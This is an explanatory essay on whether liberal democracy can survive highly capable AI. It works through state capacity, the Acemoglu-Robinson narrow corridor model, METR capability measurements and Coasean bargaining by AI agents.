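# Can liberal democracy survive highly capable AI? State capacity, courts and autocratic lock-in

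## Liberal democracy, state capacity and the argument to be tested

In a liberal democracy, fairly elected representatives govern within limits set by individual rights, independent courts and the rule of law. This form of government took shape in Europe and North America over roughly three centuries, and most people have never lived under it. Since 2023 a few writers have argued that it also depends on human labour being expensive. Suing, auditing, monitoring, bargaining and administering take people's time, and AI may soon do much of that work for very little money. Whether liberal democracy could survive that change is an open question.

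The argument in its current form comes largely from Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. He began it in the foundation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). The first essay opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. A society built on the assumption that these block sight must then change its customs, line its walls or police the glasses. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) put the argument in academic form, drawing on public administration research. Hammond returned to it in a February 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation. Topics included courts and regulators being flooded with claims, near-complete enforcement of existing laws, and Estonia's digital government.

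### Elections and rights

Fair elections and protected rights usually occur together, but a country can have one without the other. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately, using data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project for which more than 4,200 scholars and country experts rate the world's political systems. The report defines an electoral democracy as one that holds free and fair multiparty elections for the executive, with satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law.

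Türkiye holds elections but lacks the rights that liberal democracy requires. Opposition parties run there and sometimes win big cities, but in March 2025 the authorities jailed Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, the president's strongest rival. Nord and colleagues class the country as an electoral autocracy, the most common type of regime in the world.

Rights without elections are rarer. The clearest modern case is Hong Kong in the last decades of British rule. London appointed the governor, and voters did not directly elect any legislators until 1991. Yet the courts were independent and the press was largely free. Residents could not defend these protections by voting, and the protections lasted only as long as London, and later Beijing, chose to keep them. Nord and colleagues now class Hong Kong as a closed autocracy and list its government among the decade's worst for media censorship.

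### A decline that began before AI

Liberal democracy is in decline by the V-Dem standard. Nord and colleagues count 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025, down from 45 in 2009, with 7 percent of the world's people living in them. Including electoral democracies raises that share to 26 percent. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic and only 18 more democratic. The totals are uncertain because some countries are close to a threshold. The best estimate is 87 democracies of both kinds, but the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Freedom House's separate count, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*, also shows a decline. It reports that 21 percent of people live in countries rated Free, and that freedom declined in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35.

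AI cannot be the main cause of this, because most of it came too early. The average country's V-Dem score peaked in 2012, and the score weighted by population peaked in 2003. The number of countries sliding towards autocracy reached its record of 50 in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. (The fall to 44 since then is no comfort, since in Russia and Türkiye the slide ended because autocracy had won.)

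The methods are also old. Nord and colleagues count 44 governments now moving towards autocracy, of which 32 censor the media and 30 repress civil society. Freedom House attributes the losses of 2025 to military coups, violence against peaceful protesters and efforts to weaken constitutional safeguards. The United States lost its rank as a liberal democracy that year. Its V-Dem score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in twelve months, while its scores for elections held steady. The V-Dem team attributes the decline to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency.

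Older digital technology may have contributed to the decline of democracy. Bullock and colleagues cite the view that the internet and social media made it easier to mobilise crowds against incumbents, both in the Arab Spring and in Western populism. Those technologies differ from AI that does the work of clerks and lawyers. Anyone who blames AI for a future loss of democracy will have to separate its effect from a decline already well under way.

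### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, whether in taxation, policing, the courts or public services. It differs from the size of government, meaning how much a state spends or how many people it employs, though people often confuse the two. A large state can be incapable. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a system that flagged fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department had staff, a budget and correct information, but it followed up late and inconsistently because it had no settled process for acting on the flags. By contrast, Hammond's second essay cites Switzerland, which leaves much of its governing to 26 cantons and still ranks near the top of indices of freedom and human development.

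Capacity also differs from despotic power, a term the sociologist Michael Mann introduced in the 1980s for what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. A warlord who can shoot a critic but cannot collect an income tax has despotic power and little capacity. Denmark is close to the reverse. Its tax agency fills in most people's returns for them, and its liberal democracy score is among the three highest in the world.

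Hammond argues that weakening the state can make people less free, because individual rights and the rule of law have historically depended on strong central governments that can raise money and run an administration. If he is right, AI could harm liberal democracy by reducing a state's capacity, and also by letting a capable state govern without public consent.

### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, summarises their abilities in a figure called the time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon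 of about an hour. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled humans on coding and optimisation, but did worse on work that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

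The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

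For this argument, highly capable AI means AI that does most desk-based work at least as well as skilled people, at low cost and in many copies. Bullock and colleagues set a similar bar, requiring AI to match or outdo nine out of ten skilled adults at most kinds of thinking work. Meeting that bar takes much more breadth than reaching a long time horizon does. METR itself warns that a horizon of a full working day would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, they suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, and a computer can score them. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success, and the same is broadly true of a benefits appeal or a planning dispute.

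*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence on the size of the gap. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times longer than the reported ones. So AI in late 2026 is excellent at some desk work, uneven at the rest, and improving fast. Its low cost and the number of copies may matter more for politics than exceptional ability does. A million cheap, adequate AI lawyers would do more to change who can afford to go to court than one outstanding AI lawyer would.

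### The five premises

Hammond and his co-authors do not set their case out as a numbered argument, but it comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. Liberal democracy depends on a rough balance of power between state and society.
2. That balance relies on certain tasks being costly in human labour.
3. AI lowers those costs unequally, and faster than institutions adapt.
4. The unequal change favours private owners or rulers.
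5. At least one of the resulting outcomes could become very hard to reverse.

The full conclusion needs all five premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. There would still be cause for worry if only some of the premises were true. Without premise 5, for example, countries could still go through a bad few decades before recovering.

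**Balance.** The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the range in which state and society are evenly enough matched for liberty to last. For Premise 1 to be true, liberty must weaken because one side has outgrown the other, whichever side that is. Bullock and colleagues take this view, arguing that free institutions do not enforce themselves and persist only while historical, social and technological conditions happen to suit them. Alternatively, wealth, habit or well-drafted constitutions may keep democracies standing more or less regardless of which side is stronger, in which case a shift in power would do much less damage.

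**Costly labour.** Few tenants sue their landlords, and no police force stops every speeding driver. Premise 2 requires that the system depends on some of this inaction. The expense of a lawsuit would have to be part of what keeps courts from being overwhelmed, and the expense of watching people part of what keeps governments from watching everyone. The premise also requires that no written rule would do the same job once the expense had gone. A country whose judges already enforce a law against mass surveillance depends less on surveillance being expensive, so the premise has to be checked task by task. Economists call many of these expenses transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, reaching an agreement and enforcing it.

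If AI made cases as easy to judge as to file, courts could handle more of them. Premise 3 holds only if AI makes one task in such a pair easy well before the other. Hammond expects this because he thinks AI will spread much faster through the private sector than through government.

The speed half of premise 3 depends on how quickly governments, people and firms adopt AI. At METR's pace, a legislature that took two years to pass a statute would face models with time horizons about a hundred times longer than when it started, but Bullock and colleagues warn against conflating what AI can do with where people have deployed it. Old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff and public distrust slow adoption everywhere. For premise 3 to be true, these obstacles must slow courts and ministries more than they slow the people and firms that deal with them.

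The "or" in premise 4 joins two opposite fears. In one, the state becomes so good at surveillance and control that society can no longer resist. In the other, firms and private associations take over security, dispute settlement and regulation because the state can't keep up. Hammond thinks liberal governments are more likely to end up weaker than the rest of society, partly because constitutional rights bind the state more tightly than they bind companies. He adds that governments that see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will be tempted to clamp down.

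The premise is hard to refute when stated this loosely, because almost any shift in power would support it. A version worth testing has to specify who gains, in which kind of country and how. It also has to rule out two better outcomes. The two pressures might roughly cancel out, or ordinary people might gain as much as anyone, with AI agents to press their claims and better ways of reaching their representatives. Hammond's third essay is mostly a grim forecast for the United States, but it still allows for open societies in the 2040s with AI-strengthened governments on the Estonian model.

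**Hard to reverse.** Countries still return from autocracy to democracy. Of the 18 that Nord and colleagues found to be democratising in 2025, ten were reversing an earlier slide, including Brazil and Poland, and about 70 percent of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. To keep rulers in power despite that record, AI would have to prevent what removed earlier ones, such as election defeats or officials and soldiers refusing to obey. The extreme case is autocratic lock-in, where a regime remains so unlikely to end in any given year that it could last for a very long time. Private control could also be hard to undo, because a state that has handed over many of its functions may no longer employ anyone who knows how to take them back. In the future that Hammond sketches, the American government has handed over so many that it could not build its own cloud computing infrastructure if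 it wanted to.

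## The balance of power between state and society

Premise 1, that liberal democracy depends on a rough balance between state and society, comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, in which they argue the point through history. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, their 2022 paper in the *American Political Science Review*, makes the mechanism easier to see with a mathematical model.

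In the model, an elite controls the state, and everyone else makes up society. The elite builds state capacity, which political scientists usually measure by how much tax a government can raise. Society builds its capacity to organise through assemblies, parties, unions and shared customs, and can use it to vote, strike, protest or fight. Both kinds of capacity have peaceful uses, but each side also needs its own to stop the other from taking everything.

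### How the contest works

Write $s_t$ for the state's capacity at time $t$ and $x_t$ for society's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The elite wins the contest for power if

$$s_t \ge x_t + \sigma_t$$

where $\sigma_t$ is luck. Luck favours either side equally often, and small strokes of it are more common than large ones. The winner takes the country's whole income, which the basic model fixes at 1. The elite's chance of winning is $H(s_t - x_t)$, where $H$ gives the probability that luck falls below a certain value, so only the gap between the two sides matters.

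The value of a little extra capacity is $h$, the slope of $H$. It is greatest when the two sides are evenly matched, because a small addition could decide the outcome. When the gap is wide, extra capacity barely changes either side's chances, so the weaker side gives up and the stronger side relaxes. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

If society invests at a rate $i^x$, it pays

$$\tilde{C}_x = c_x(i^x) + \max\{\gamma_x - x,\ 0\}\, i^x$$

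The first term is the ordinary cost of investing. The second is an extra cost that applies only while society's capacity is below the threshold $\gamma_x$. The elite's cost has the same form. For example, a country's first tax office has to train staff and survey property before it collects anything, and later ones can build on that work. Capacity also depreciates at a constant rate $\delta$, so each side has to invest that much to keep its capacity constant.

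Each side invests until a little more would cost as much as it was worth. Society's capacity therefore changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = \max\{(c_x')^{-1}(h(x-s) - \max\{\gamma_x - x,\ 0\}),\ 0\} - \delta$$

The expression in brackets is the benefit of investing minus the surcharge. The function $(c_x')^{-1}$ converts that into the amount worth investing, and the last term subtracts the wear. Swapping $x$ and $s$ gives the equation for the elite.

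Acemoglu and Robinson simulate the model with $c(i) = 3.25i^2$ for both sides, $\gamma = 0.35$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Their curve for luck makes $h$ equal to 1 when the sides are level and 0.5 when the gap is 0.5. With these numbers each side invests its net benefit divided by 6.5. (A footnote to the simulation sets the country's income at 0.6 instead of 1, but at that value even equal rivals would shrink.)

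If both sides start at 0.5, each invests 0.154 per period and loses 0.1 to wear, for a gain of 0.054. Because they stay level, the incentive to invest never weakens, and after about nine periods both reach the maximum of 1, the outcome called the inclusive state.

If society's capacity starts at 0.2 and the state's at 0.7, the benefit of investing is only 0.5, so the elite invests 0.077, which is too little to offset the wear. Society also faces the surcharge and invests just 0.054. Both capacities shrink, but society's shrinks faster, which widens the gap and further discourages both sides from investing. Society's capacity reaches zero while the state's is still about 0.6. The state's then declines to 0.40, where upkeep is just worthwhile, leaving a despotic state. If the starting values are reversed, society ends at 0.40 and the state at zero, which is the weak state.

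The inclusive state therefore ends up with far more capacity than the despotic one, because a ruler with no serious rival at home has little reason to build more. This contradicts an older view, associated with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, that a strong ruler has to build the state before society can share in running it. The Loop's *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development* offers some evidence against Huntington's view from data for 1789 to 2019, but it covers economic growth rather than state capacity. The result also depends on the elite having no other reason to invest in the state. A dictator who fears invasion, or wants a richer country to tax, may keep building capacity long after crushing all opposition.

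The three outcomes are stable only if state and society both heavily discount the future. In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) explain that a crushed society could invest heavily until the surcharge no longer applies, then keep a share of power for good. If people cared enough about the future, they would always do this, and only the inclusive state would last. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic, since ruling families die out and states lose wars.

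### Three countries and one kind of shock

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro were more alike around 1600 than their later histories suggest. Brandenburg, which became the core of Prussia, and the Swiss cantons both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and inherited similar institutions. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous herding countries with a history of clans and feuds. The main difference was how much power rulers already had.

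Frederick William, who ruled Brandenburg-Prussia from 1640, at first had to ask assemblies called estates for money. In 1653 he obtained 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the taxes himself, in exchange for exempting the nobles. Once he had his own collectors, he began taxing without consent. His government intimidated or arrested leading opponents, and by 1659 the estates dealt only with local affairs.

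In Switzerland, men from three cantons swore in 1291 to defend one another and to accept no judge who was an outsider or had bought his office. Their joint army defeated the Habsburgs in 1315, and other cantons later joined them. The state that grew out of these alliances answered to local assemblies and elected magistrates. Montenegro's clans resisted having a state at all. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and a member of one of them assassinated him in 1860.

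War gave Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro a reason to strengthen their governments. The Habsburg threat encouraged the Swiss cantons to unite, and the Thirty Years War helped Prussia's rulers overpower the estates. Montenegro's clans fought the Ottomans continuously but still did not accept a central authority. In the model, too, the effect of a shock depends on where a country starts. The same push can move a country with a weak state into the corridor, where state and society are balanced, or move a country that is already there out of it. If AI works like this, whether it is good or bad for democracy will depend on the country.

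The evidence that the Swiss state ended up with the most capacity is thin. Prussia's tax revenue was about 5 percent of national income in 1860, and the Swiss central government's was about 1.8 percent. The cantons raised much more, but Acemoglu and Robinson found no figures for them from the period. They estimated the Swiss total at about 10 percent, partly from the split between local and federal taxes since 1965. Ranking the states by military strength might give a different result, because Prussia's recruitment rolls eventually covered at least a quarter of its male population.

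### How AI could upset the balance

In these equations, cheaper desk work would lower the cost of investing. A country where state and society both start at 0.4 normally develops an inclusive state. If AI halves the elite's cost and leaves society's unchanged, the state pulls ahead, society gives up, and the country becomes despotic with a state capacity of 0.61. Halving only society's cost produces a weak state in the same way.

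Halving both costs has the opposite effect, because it widens the corridor. At the original costs, a side that has passed the threshold keeps growing only if it is less than 0.40 behind. With both costs halved, it can be up to 0.61 behind and still keep growing. AI that lowers these costs is therefore no threat in this model if both sides get it equally. The danger arises if one side gets more of it or gets it sooner, so the argument about democracy depends heavily on premise 3.

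Bullock and colleagues think AI could give the advantage to either the state or society. They use the book's terms for the two bad outcomes, the "despotic Leviathan" and the "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. They argue that AI could lead to despotism by increasing what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, meaning how much of society a government can see and measure. Tax offices need records of income, and police need to know who was where. AI could continuously analyse these records and camera feeds, and predict what individuals will do.

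The state could weaken if AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than in government. People could use it to create false identities or financial structures too intricate for officials to follow. The sheer volume of activity by billions of AI agents acting for their users could also make society harder for the state to understand. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" and cite digital money as a precedent. Electronic payments exposed much of the informal economy to governments, notably in India, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options.

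Both routes are plausible, but Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which is likelier in any given country. Acemoglu (2024) also uses the corridor to discuss this problem, in a foreword published by the Atlantic Council. He finds AI's current direction worrying for democracy and liberty, but thinks developers could build it in less repressive ways. The model also allows for a better outcome, which tends to be overlooked in the two-sided warning. A state too weak to tax or to protect anyone might use good AI to move towards the corridor.

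The second route also blurs the model's distinction between a less capable state and a more capable society. A fraudster with a hundred false identities makes the state less capable without making society any better organised. In the model, society's capacity is its ability to act together, as the Swiss cantons did when they swore their oaths. A million people whose AI agents each file a separate complaint may overwhelm an office and still be unable to stop a government that ignores them.

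### Both dangers in one state

The model treats the state as one player with one level of capacity. Bullock and colleagues point out that real governments consist of many agencies whose aims often conflict. The Niskanen Center's *Good data on good government* divides state capacity into three parts: raising taxes, keeping order and providing public goods. AI may not improve all three at the same rate. A police force might buy a system that tracks every car in a city in the same year that a surge in appeals leaves the benefits tribunal two years behind.

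If the police grow stronger while the courts weaken, an index that averaged the two would show little change, but residents would be worse off, since the state could watch them more closely and they would wait longer for a hearing. The two dangers would also reinforce each other, because courts are part of the state but also one of the main means by which people resist the rest of it. The country would move towards despotism even though part of its state was failing.

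Capacity also varies from place to place. *State Capacity and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, García-Jimeno and Robinson, 2015) found that when one Colombian municipality builds up its local state, its neighbours have more reason to do the same, and that these spillovers account for about half the total effect. This gives some hope that capable local governments will lead their neighbours to improve. The study did not examine the gap between a country's police and its courts, so this hope does not extend to it.

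### Can anyone measure a country's position?

A theory about the balance between state and society is of limited use if nobody can tell when a country is losing that balance. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to plot the positions of twelve countries. In an exercise that cost about $15, four language models scored the power of state and society from 0 to 10 for each decade up to 2020. For each decade, a model listed the main events and then gave its scores, and it had access to its earlier scores for the same country.

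On average, the models placed Britain, France, the United States and India inside the corridor. They rated China and Iran as having strong states and weak societies, and Lebanon, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as having weak states. Songhori had expected Zambia to be rated as a weak state, but the models placed it inside the corridor, citing its multiparty democracy and peaceful transfers of power since 1991.

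The map looks sensible, but the checks on it are less encouraging. Songhori compared one model's scores with V-Dem's expert ratings. The scores for the level of society's power matched the ratings well for some countries, with a correlation of 0.89 for China, and not at all for others. Changes from decade to decade are a harder test, because two series that both rise over a century will correlate anyway. For changes in state power, the correlation was 0.15 or lower in seven of the twelve countries. Part of the problem is that V-Dem's measure of state power covers only control of territory and puts Iran in the 1880s near the top.

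The four models also did not agree closely with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.68 on changes in state power overall, but only 0.16 for India. For society, Songhori gives 0.70 in the text and 0.66 in the results table. Researchers usually treat 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Circularity is a more serious problem. The models' training data almost certainly included V-Dem's ratings and probably much writing about the book, which the scoring prompt also names. In a published example about Britain in the 1830s, the model's answer mentions that Acemoglu and Robinson use the era to illustrate balanced growth. The models may therefore be repeating the book when they put Britain in the corridor. Songhori accepts that agreement with V-Dem does not prove accuracy, and proposes the method as a cheap first pass for experts to check.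 The method can't yet show whether AI is pushing a country out of the corridor, because the corridor's edges on the map are only illustrative and the scores stop in 2020.

### Prediction or redescription

Much of the historical argument fits the theory to events whose outcome is already known. Acemoglu and Robinson think it plausible that Prussia began in or near the corridor and that war forced it out. If Prussia had become a republic, they could have used the same theory to argue that it had stayed in. To avoid this, the model would need a way to locate the corridor's edges in advance, but their proofs can describe those edges only in part.

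They do make some testable predictions. State capacity should end up highest where state and society began in balance, and the longer a country stays despotic, the harder it should be to escape despotism. For example, they expect China to have great difficulty building an inclusive state, however modern its economy becomes.

Murphy and O'Reilly (2023), in *The Expansive Corridor*, tested whether a balance between state and society predicts improvement in both, and found very little evidence that it does. Hanioğlu and Yücel (2023), in *Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor*, repeated the test for 48 countries between 1855 and 2015. With few exceptions, state and society both grew stronger, whether a country started inside the corridor, where the two are balanced, or outside it. Countries with a dominant state moved into the part of the corridor where both are strong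 in about 16 percent of ten-year periods. The figure was about 10 percent for countries that were balanced but weak on both sides, and 9 percent for countries with a dominant society.

These results count against the claim that competition between equally strong states and societies builds strong states, but they are not decisive. Both scores rose almost everywhere over those 160 years, and the researchers had to choose where to draw the corridor. Their measure of state capacity also includes the rule of law as one of its four components, and the rule of law partly reflects limits on the state. In one version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, balance helps only after both sides pass a minimum strength. That could explain why weak, balanced countries did not do better, though it also makes the theory harder to refute.

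Premise 1 does not depend on the full theory, only on the claim that liberty fades when one side becomes far stronger, and neither test measured that. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argues in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson* that the theory confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Her objection does little to weaken the premise, which requires only that balance be necessary for liberty.

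Her other, more troublesome objection is that the theory neglects ideas, above all liberalism itself. If officials and voters believe in rights strongly enough, a state might gain overwhelming power and still not use it against its citizens. British Hong Kong's freedoms survived this way for decades, but only as long as its rulers chose. Ideas may protect liberty for a long time without a balance of power, but relying on them is risky.

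### Who counts as society?

In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of Acemoglu and Robinson's book, Dixit (2021) argues that "state" and "society" each need to be broken down further, and that Acemoglu and Robinson should address examples that don't fit their argument. They define society as non-elites, meaning ordinary citizens and non-governmental organisations, and acknowledge that they leave out divisions within either side to keep the model simple.

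A company that owns one of the few leading AI systems fits neither category. It is not the model's elite, because it does not control the state, and its owners are hardly ordinary citizens. If such companies became more powerful than the government, the result would count in the model as a weak state dominated by society. That description made sense for Montenegro because the clans included most of the population, but it would make little sense for a country where a few firms held the power and most people had no say in either the firms or the government.

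Ownership also affects how much capacity AI gives everyone else. A union that organises with rented AI can lose it if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws the service, perhaps under government pressure. The model would need at least a third player to describe this, one able to side with the state against the public or with the public against the state. With three players, a government and an AI company could be evenly matched while ordinary people had almost no power over either.

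## Transaction costs and the work governments do

Governments regulate noise, license taxis and tax pollution, although people could in principle settle these matters among themselves. The narrow corridor model doesn't explain why. A common answer in economics is that private agreements cost too much. If so, AI that makes agreements cheap could remove part of the reason for giving governments this work. This is one way premise 2, that the balance between state and society relies on costly human labour, could be true.

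### Why firms exist and governments regulate

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if prices coordinate an economy so well. Inside a company, a worker changes departments because a manager says so, even though no price has changed. The same people could work as independent contractors and bargain over every task. Coase answered that using prices is itself expensive, because someone has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of that effort, but the buyer rarely knows years ahead exactly what work will be needed. Employment avoids this problem because the worker agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits.

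Management is costly too, which stops one firm from taking over the whole economy. *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (Coase, 1988) places the limit at the point where organising one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Firms should therefore shrink when contracts become cheaper and grow when management does.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, applied similar reasoning to people who harm their neighbours. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays the $3. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep the steer, which he gives up by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps it only if it is worth more. When bargaining is free, the law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

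Economists call this the Coase theorem, although Coase thought free bargaining very unrealistic. Smoke from a factory may affect thousands of people, and the cost of getting them all to agree can easily exceed the benefit. A single company could buy all the affected land and settle the matter internally, but such a company would be hard to manage. A government can order the factory to burn cleaner fuel. Coase called government a "super-firm" because it can seize property, use police to enforce its orders, and avoid the market altogether. He also warned that officials make mistakes, face political pressure and have no competitors, so the cheapest course is often to put up with the harm.

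### A noisy factory

Suppose a factory's noise costs 1,000 neighbours $50 each, a total of $50,000, and the factory could stop it for $30,000. Stopping the noise would leave the factory and its neighbours $20,000 better off overall. If the factory has a legal right to be noisy, the neighbours would each have to pay it $30 to stop.

They also have to find one another, agree on shares, draw up a contract and check that the factory keeps to it. If that costs each neighbour $40 in time and legal fees, bargaining costs $40,000, twice the gain from the deal, and the noise continues. If AI agents do the same work for $1 per neighbour, bargaining costs $1,000 and each neighbour pays $31 in total to end a $50 nuisance. The deal becomes worthwhile once bargaining costs less than $20 per neighbour.

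Lawmakers could have reached the same result without any bargaining by giving the neighbours a right to quiet. The factory would then have spent $30,000 on silence, because buying everyone's consent would have cost at least $50,000. But this works only if lawmakers guess the costs correctly. If silence had cost $80,000, the same right would have made the factory spend that much to prevent $50,000 of harm, because bargaining at $40 a head would have raised the price of the neighbours' consent to at least $90,000. As Coase stressed, the law's initial assignment of rights matters a great deal when bargaining is expensive.

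More generally, if $n$ people each need $c$ worth of bargaining and the change would gain $G$, a private deal is worthwhile when

$$nc < G$$

and it beats regulation when

$$nc < S$$

where $S$ is what the government would spend to get the same result, including the damage from rules that fit badly. If $S$ is $10,000, regulation is the better choice when bargaining costs $40 a head, and a private deal is better at $1. But AI can also make inspectors cheaper. If it cuts $S$ to $500, regulation wins again. The boundary between state and market depends on which cost falls further, and a company that could buy the whole neighbourhood adds a third cost to the comparison.

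### What Hammond and Krier expect

Hammond applies Coase's theory of the firm to governments. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that states took on more work as industrial society grew more complicated, because roads, bridges and pollution involve too many competing interests for people to negotiate among themselves. Taxing a polluter by an estimate of the damage is crude, but it is much cheaper than having everyone bargain over air quality. Governments also reduce the need for negotiation by setting common standards, such as time zones and units of measurement.

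Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation uses taxis to show what happens when these costs fall. Cities used to regulate taxis because a passenger on the street couldn't compare prices or know whether a driver was any good. Uber and Lyft let passengers find drivers, see prices in advance and leave ratings. Hammond writes that in markets such as New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and much of the regulation passed from a public commission to private platforms. He expects AI to do the same to many other parts of government, including some courts and policing.

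The taxi example is mixed. The platforms took over quality control, but New York kept the decisions about congestion and wages, which affect people who aren't party to the ride. The city never stopped licensing drivers, and in 2018 it capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set a minimum rate of pay for drivers.

Hammond's own second essay also includes evidence that easier access to information can enlarge the state. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, comparing places that railways and the telegraph reached at different times. The bureaucracy grew where politicians could monitor distant officials more easily. Before that, politicians had relied on small organisations held together by personal trust. Hammond leaves open whether AI will have the same effect, since regulators could use it to write extremely detailed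 rules or to automate compliance and employ far fewer staff.

AI could also lead firms to grow. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that AI agents can share information almost instantly and that designers can try to build them not to shirk, which would remove two of the usual limits on a company's size. In a model they describe, falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants operating in many industries. Coase's theory therefore implies that AI will move the boundaries between state, firm and market, but does not predict the direction.

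Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the 2025 paper with Bullock and Hammond, is more confident that ordinary people will gain. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. If your child has asthma, your agent would charge diesel lorries to use your street, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition against a polluter almost instantly, which is far more than most residents' associations can manage now.

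Krier suggests that for some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, agents could switch from bidding to a democratic mode, in which each person has equal weight regardless of wealth. The state would stop planning in detail and become a "framework guarantor" that defines rights, enforces contracts and protects people from violence.

### Neighbours who hide what they want

Bargaining can fail even without transaction costs, because people have reasons to misstate what a deal is worth to them. In the noise example, suppose each neighbour's agent pays according to how much its owner claims to dislike the noise. An owner who claims not to mind pays nothing and still gets the quiet if enough others pay. But if more than 400 of the 1,000 neighbours do this, the rest can't raise $30,000 even if each pays the full $50.

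The problem arises even with two people. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer and a seller who each know only what the object is worth to themselves. It proves that if the two values are independent and vary continuously over overlapping ranges, and either person can walk away, no bargaining procedure can ensure that every worthwhile sale takes place without an outside subsidy.

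For example, suppose both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48, so they miss a sale that would have gained them $20 in total. A sale happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, yet Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure yields a higher total gain on average. This procedure misses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales but loses only about 16 percent of the possible gain, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones. A subsidy large enough to make all the worthwhile sales happen would cost as much on average as the total gain from those sales.

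Large groups are much worse at bargaining. Suppose the neighbours have a right to quiet nights, and the factory would gain $60,000 from a night shift. Half of the 1,000 neighbours would suffer $20 of harm and half would suffer $80, which comes to $50,000, so the shift is worthwhile. But the factory can't tell how much each neighbour would lose. In a group this large, one person's answer hardly affects whether the shift goes ahead, so a neighbour who would lose $20 may as well claim $80. The factory then has to offer everyone $80, at a total cost of $80,000, and gives up. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves more generally that if everyone must agree and people's values are private and independent, the chance that a group approves a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows.

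Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with holdouts. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines these into a single offer to the developer. He argues that exaggerating is pointless, because everyone gets the same price and too high a number could prevent the deal. That may be true for a dozen homeowners, but with a thousand, each of whom can refuse, the risk that one person's exaggeration prevents the deal is small. A common price also has to satisfy the person who demands the most, so in the night-shift example it would again be $80.

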